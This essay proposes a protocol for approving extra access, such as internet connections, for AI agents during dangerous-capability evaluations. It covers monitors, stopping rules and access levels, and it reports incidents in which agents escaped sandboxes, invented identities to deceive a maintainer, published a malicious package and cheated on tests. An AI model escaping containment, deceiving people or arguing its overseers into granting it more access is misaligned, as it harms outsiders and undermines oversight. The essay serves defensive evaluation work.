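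AI evaluators can usually wait for approval of a change more easily than biologists can. They can pause an agent, save its state and resume days later from the same point. A biologist can't pause an infection in a group of animals, and may lose the whole experiment by stopping to ask for approval. For an AI evaluator, the delay takes staff time and patience but doesn't lose data, unless the evaluator's access to the model is about to end.

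The most important difference is that an agent, unlike a microbe, can understand the experiment. It can read the protocol, recognise the test environment and change its behaviour because someone may be watching. Its good behaviour in a sandbox is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a microbe's failure to infect an animal. A committee would have to consider what the evaluators plan to tell the agent as well as what they plan to connect it to.

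In biology, the request for a riskier experiment always comes from a person, whom the committee can question and hold responsible. In an AI evaluation, the agent being tested can also ask for the change. An agent that fails a task may write a clear and reasonable explanation of why it needs the internet, and the evaluator may simply pass it on to the committee. The committee should treat that explanation as one of the test results and ask the evaluator to justify access without relying on it.

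## What would a protocol for granting affordances look like?

If reviewers can't rely on the agent's explanation of why it needs the internet, they need other grounds for deciding. Several organisations wrote new rules on internet access after the incidents of summer 2026, and those rules already contain most of the parts of a protocol for granting affordances mid-study.

### The new rules on internet access

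AISI now requires evaluators to actively justify internet access, a change it announced in its incident report. It also said it would design evaluations on the assumption that a capable model may try to go beyond its remit, and would monitor them as they ran with tools that could flag or block out-of-scope actions. It was also adding checks that each task could be solved by the intended route.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations while it worked on this, and reported on 1 October that it had made all three changes with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. But "actively justified" could mean very little. An evaluator might just write that attackers have internet access, which was one of AISI's original reasons for leaving it open. The rule will constrain evaluators only if someone else has to accept their justification.

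Anthropic's rules are more detailed. On 31 August, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, which it also follows itself:

- The sandbox has no internet access by default. Its only outside connection is to the model's API, the interface through which software sends requests to the model, and the keys to the API stay outside the sandbox. Partners verify all this before every evaluation.
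- Before the runs begin, the model looks for weaknesses in the sandbox, first by studying its configuration and then by trying to escape. People supervise closely, and the model has instructions to stop and report if it gets out.
- Partners confirm that the task is solvable in principle.
- Every prompt lists the targets, the permitted actions and the network boundaries, phrased as instructions.
- A monitor that knows the scope watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If a run goes out of scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the run.

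The phrasing matters because of what happened in July. If someone leaves a connection open by mistake, "You should not access the internet" is still a valid instruction, but "You do not have internet access" becomes false. A model that believes the false statement has a reason to treat every site it reaches as simulated.

Some evaluations need the internet. In those cases Anthropic works with the evaluators to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of scope. This differs from AISI's test, which concerns whether the study needs the access at all. Evaluators should have to pass both tests, since they may need access that they can't control, or be able to control access that they don't need. (In October, Anthropic went further and suspended live access for its own evaluations.)

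OpenAI has been less specific. In August, it promised to review how it assesses outside testers' requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, and how it sets stop conditions. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how OpenAI moved its own training and evaluation to offline environments, then used its strongest models to attack them. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet, so evaluators shouldn't assume that an environment is offline until a capable model has tried to get out of it.

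The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026, is mainly for the senior leaders who authorise such tests. It recommends working out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions and network access. It also recommends using short-lived credentials that can be quickly revoked and testing emergency shutdown procedures. It advises against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

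Evaluators carry out most of these checks before an evaluation starts. If they open the network on the second day, the first day's checks were done on a set-up that no longer exists. The simplest remedy is to treat any new outside connection as the start of a new evaluation and repeat the checks. Anthropic has done something similar with its training environments. In April 2026 it froze all changes to them for about a month, flagged more than 10% of them for problems, and made every repaired environment pass review again before reuse.

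### What the law requires

Few legal rules cover how to run an evaluation. Companies that sign the European Commission's code of practice agree to elicit their models' capabilities as well as realistic attackers could, and to include open-ended testing that might reveal unexpected behaviour. Both commitments give evaluators reasons to grant a model more access. The code also lets companies treat a change in affordances as a trigger for a new evaluation, but it doesn't seem to specify who should approve such a change during a test.

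California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from using their models internally. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, but losing control of a model counts as one only if somebody dies or is injured. If a developer had run AISI's July test in California, it probably wouldn't have had to report the result as a loss of control. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also focuses on published frameworks and incident reports.

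US federal testing of models' hacking ability is voluntary (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026). Britain doesn't require testing either. AISI can't legally compel companies to share their models, so it relies on their goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). The British government was considering a legal requirement for testing before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. Such a law would strengthen AISI's position, but it wouldn't make the tests safer unless it also covered how evaluators run them.

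Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework. These frameworks mainly cover which abilities require stronger safeguards, and none seems to include a rule on giving a model more access during a test.

### What goes into a request

An evaluator who wants to grant an affordance mid-study could fill this gap with a written request of about a page. Evaluators would need one for anything that lets the agent reach a system outside the sandbox, for any working credential, and for information that could make the agent much better at causing harm. They wouldn't need one for repairs, longer runs in a checked sandbox, or true statements about the existing set-up.

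Most of the request has some basis in existing rules, although each part goes beyond them somewhere.

| Part of the request | Existing basis | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| The question, and what each likely result would mean | The International Network's advice to draft the report before the experiment | Doing this again for a change partway through |
| Why the present set-up can't answer it | AISI's rule on justifying internet access | Extending the rule to tools, credentials and context |
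| The narrowest grant that could answer it | The advice in *Securing AI testing environments* to limit permissions | Explaining why each narrower option would fail |
| The harm the model could do if it is as capable as is plausible | AISI's assumption that a capable model may exceed its remit | Disregarding the model's failures in the current study |
| The monitoring | Anthropic's live monitoring | Naming a person who is on duty throughout |
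| The stopping rule | Anthropic's practice of ending runs that go out of scope | Counting blocked attempts, and closing the connection for every run |
| The expiry date | The short-lived credentials in *Securing AI testing environments* | Ending the approval as well as the credentials |
| An approver outside the study | Biosafety committees and the European rules for testing banks | Requiring one for AI evaluations |

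Evaluators are most likely to misjudge the harm a grant could do, because the agent has usually just failed at something and looks weak. But the reason for making the grant is that the agent may be much more capable than its score suggests. An evaluator who thinks the agent might break into servers if it had one more page of information can't consistently assume that it is too weak to do any damage with a browser. Until there is better evidence, the evaluator should assume that the agent could do what the most capable comparable models have done. After July 2026, that includes inventing people to deceive a software maintainer and publishing a malicious package.

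The estimate should also cover who the agent could reach through this particular grant, and whether anyone could undo what it did.

A stopping rule works best if the person on duty doesn't have to interpret it. With a rule like "Stop if the agent behaves dangerously", people may argue about what counts as dangerous just when they need to act quickly. "Stop if the agent requests an address that isn't on the list" is clear enough for software to apply. A blocked request should also trigger the stop, because it shows what the agent would have done without the block.

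The approval should end on a set date, after a set number of runs, or when the developer supplies a new version of the model, whichever comes first.

The approver can come from the organisation's security team, if it has one. Another option is an internal team like the one described in Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*. Irregular, whose test environment had exposed models from several developers to the internet, is setting up this team to challenge its own assumptions about security and containment. A small evaluator might have to swap approvers with another organisation. The approver needs to see the logs as well as the evaluator's summary, and must not have a stake in the result or the deadline.

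Withdrawing access needs no approval. Anyone working on the study can cut the connection immediately, and so can the monitoring software. Staff should practise this before the first run, because the switch might close one route to the internet and leave another open.

Restoring access needs approval, but it shouldn't take long after a false alarm. If staff know it will take a week to get a connection back, they will hesitate to cut it. They will find it easier to be cautious if an approver can check the log and restore access the same afternoon.

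### Four levels of access

Requests would be quicker to write and judge if evaluators and approvers used the same few standard levels. The levels below are inferred from the practices above and from the substitutes that evaluators already use.

| Level | What the agent can do | Main remaining risk | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Substitutes | Use simulated tools, saved pages and copied servers | The substitute misleads the evaluators, or the agent escapes | The study's lead, unless the material itself is dangerous |
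| 2. Read-only | Fetch pages from listed sites | The agent sends information out or gets round the limits | One approver outside the study |
| 3. Supervised actions | Ask a person to carry out each outgoing action | The person approves a harmless-looking step in a harmful plan | The approver and the owners of the systems involved |
| 4. Open access | Reach anything online | The agent harms people who never agreed to take part | A committee that includes outsiders |

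At level 2, the agent sends each request to a separate program instead of using its own browser. The program fetches the page only if the address is on the list. The list should leave out sites that carry solutions to the exercise, since AISI reported in July 2026 finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

Level 3 comes after level 2 because it allows actions that change something outside the sandbox, even though a person sees each one first. It also takes the most staff time.

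Evaluators would move the model up a level only if they had a question that the current level couldn't answer. Good behaviour at the current level wouldn't be enough. Most studies would never get past level 2.

### A request from start to finish

Suppose the evaluator with the stuck agent has told it that the network is closed and has run a second model, which stalled at the same point. The designers' notes show that the human testers didn't have the manufacturer's page. The evaluator therefore requests an hour of open internet access, arguing that a real attacker would have it. In the request, the evaluator rates the risk as low because the agent hasn't managed to break into anything.

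The approver refuses. The evaluator wants to know about one page, and open access would let the agent contact anyone online to find it. The low risk rating depends on the agent being weak, and the evaluator doesn't know whether it is. There is also no plan for watching the agent during the hour. The approver explains this in a few lines and points out that the evaluator can try level 1 without asking anyone outside the study.

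The evaluator gives fresh copies of the agent a saved copy of the page. They get further than before but still fail, and the logs show them requesting other pages from the same site. The obvious next step is to save the whole site. In this case, though, the site generates many of its pages in response to searches, so the evaluator can't collect them all beforehand. The second request is for level 2:

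- **Question:** Can the agent break in if it can search the manufacturer's documentation? If it can, the offline score hid an ability that the developer needs to know about. If it can't, missing documentation probably wasn't the main obstacle.
- **Present set-up:** The saved page helped, but the agents then needed pages that exist only as search results.
- **Grant:** Searches of up to 100 characters on the documentation site, and permission to read the results. The program that fetches pages will refuse everything else.
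- **Possible harm:** A very capable agent might use the search box to attack the site, or find a way through the program to the rest of the internet.
- **Monitoring:** Software checks each search before sending it, and a named member of staff is on duty during every run.
- **Stopping rule:** Any attempt to attack the site, reach another address or submit anything except a search ends the run and closes the connection for all the others.
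- **Expiry:** After 20 runs, at six o'clock on Friday, or when the developer changes the model.
- **Approver:** A member of the security team who isn't working on the study.

This time the approver agrees, on two conditions. Staff must first use an ordinary program to check that no other address is reachable, and someone must confirm that the manufacturer still owns the site. The second check is needed because a harmless address in an old test can later belong to a stranger. People register new domain names all the time, so Irregular now recommends revalidating evaluations before each run.

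In the seventh run, the agent learns that the manufacturer offers a free trial of its program and tries to register under an invented name. The software blocks the attempt, ends the run and closes the connection, so the person on duty doesn't have to decide whether a false name on a trial form is serious enough to justify stopping.

The evaluator now asks for level 3, so that a person could approve the registration. The approver refuses again, because it is simpler for a member of staff to register under their own name, download the trial and, if the licence allows it, put a copy in the sandbox. The agent can then study the program without deceiving anyone.

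The evaluator includes the blocked registration in the final report alongside the scores. The evaluation was meant to measure hacking skill, but it also showed that the agent will invent an identity to finish a task. Finding out what else the agent would do with unrestricted internet access requires a separate study.

### What the protocol might miss

Evaluators who follow these rules may miss a dangerous ability because an approver refused the only test that would have revealed it. Nobody will know how often this happens, because refused tests don't get run. Irregular argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical to a realistic test.

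AISI's experience suggests that the loss is bearable, since it could resume most of its work under tighter controls. But the tests that are hardest to run safely may also matter most. The evaluators can at least report each refusal as a gap in the evidence and describe what the agent might have been able to do. This won't help much if the developer is free to release the model anyway.

Under Anthropic's practices, outside evaluators who want internet access for an unreleased model must arrange it with Anthropic. The company has a legitimate interest in the decision, because it knows the model best and will share the blame if the model attacks someone. But it also benefits if the model appears less dangerous. An evaluator that depends on a developer's goodwill for access to its next model, as AISI does, may be reluctant to push back. The developer should be able to block a grant, but the evaluator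 should then be free to say so publicly.

### Delay

Approval also takes time, which outside evaluators often lack. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations across several models, so a committee that meets weekly would be too slow. If a single approver took four hours to answer, the wait would use 6% to 8% of that time. Irregular could tolerate one such delay, but not five.

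Evaluators can avoid most of the waiting for approval by getting levels approved in advance, as banks' testers do when they agree beforehand on which leg-ups they may use. Before the study, the approver might allow level 2 for three named documentation sites if at least half of the first ten runs stall while looking for information. The evaluator could then open the connection as soon as that happened.

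Advance approval covers only what someone anticipated. When AISI developed its sandboxing tools, it found that it is hard to predict what an agent will need to access, how proficient it will be, or whether it will pursue goals of its own. Evaluators would still have to wait for approval of anything not on the list, and in a three-day evaluation they would sometimes run out of time. It is better to lose some of those tests than to let the people under the most pressure approve their own requests.

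### When approval becomes a habit

An approver who has seen 50 sensible requests may not read the next one carefully. Something similar happened at Anthropic, where automated monitors flagged faulty training environments but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false positives. Anthropic says some flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have as a result.

Alarms can wear people down in the same way. Irregular found that its models went after real targets in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. At that rate, a monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of runs would raise at least 100 false alarms for every real one. Agents deliberately given internet access would probably go after real targets more often, but staff could still get used to ignoring the monitor.

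Narrow grants make monitoring easier. Irregular's difficulty is that an agent doing its job in a hacking test looks much like an agent attacking someone, so a general-purpose monitor flags both. A list of permitted addresses avoids much of this problem, because the monitor only has to detect requests to other addresses. This check can't detect an attack on a listed site, so someone still has to watch what the agent sends there.

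To test approvers, an organisation could occasionally submit a request with a deliberate flaw, such as a missing stopping rule. A second person could also review a random sample of past decisions. Counting refusals is less informative, because an approver who never refuses may be careless, or the evaluators may have learned not to ask for anything unreasonable. These checks don't guarantee that people will keep paying attention, so the software should enforce the limits even when an approver has been too generous.

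### Attackers don't need permission

An evaluator who connects an unreleased model to the internet may be giving it an opportunity that no attacker has yet been able to give it. AISI noted that the models in its July test weren't commercially available in the configurations it used, which had the developers' hacking filters switched off. Some evaluators may feel that a protocol holds back only the people trying to help, because criminals won't follow one, but this objection is weaker for unreleased models.

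The objection is stronger for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without safeguards. AISI found that recent ones performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Attackers may therefore have an unrestricted model of similar ability within months, and defenders need to know before then what such a model can do. An approval that takes an afternoon or even a week uses little of that time, but a three-month process would use about half of it or more.

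### Who speaks for outsiders

In most of these decisions, everyone who has a say wants the evaluation to go ahead. The developer wants to release its model, the evaluators want an answer, and even an independent approver probably works for one of them. The people the agent might attack usually find out afterwards, if at all. After its July incident, AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted. That was right, but it was too late to ask those users whether they wanted to take part.

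Evaluators can consult the owners of named systems. At level 3, they can ask a company whether an agent may open an account on its site, and the company can set conditions or refuse. Level 2 is less clear-cut. Evaluators hardly need to ask a site's owner before an agent reads a public page, but they should check whether the site permits automated visits and ask before sending it thousands of requests.

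American biosafety committees include at least two members from the surrounding community. That arrangement doesn't suit open internet access, because an agent could deceive a volunteer programmer in another country as easily as a company next door. Evaluators could instead invite people from the groups that agents have targeted, such as open-source maintainers and the staff who run public software registries. These people would know things that evaluators may not, including how little time a volunteer has to examine a suspicious contribution.

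A national cyber agency could also take part. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has already helped AISI tighten its security, and its staff understand attacks better than most committee members would. But it is one government body advising another, and its main concern is Britain's security, so it would be an odd choice to represent a maintainer in Brazil.

Whoever represents outsiders should be able to object on their behalf but not consent for them. If a respected maintainer on the committee points out that a test would put other maintainers at risk, that should be enough to stop it. But the maintainer can't agree on a stranger's behalf to receive malicious code. Evaluators would therefore have to refuse level 4 whenever an agent could plausibly do serious harm to people who haven't agreed to take part, which is nearly always the case for the most capable models with their safeguards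 off.

Any such arrangement would currently be voluntary. Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors as well as public releases. A dangerous-capability evaluation with live internet access fits that description. Lawmakers could start by requiring evaluators to tell people promptly when an agent has targeted them and to pay for any damage. If AI evaluators had to carry insurance, as European banks' external testers do, an insurer would want to know before the test began what the agent could reach, and would have reason to refuse to cover open access.
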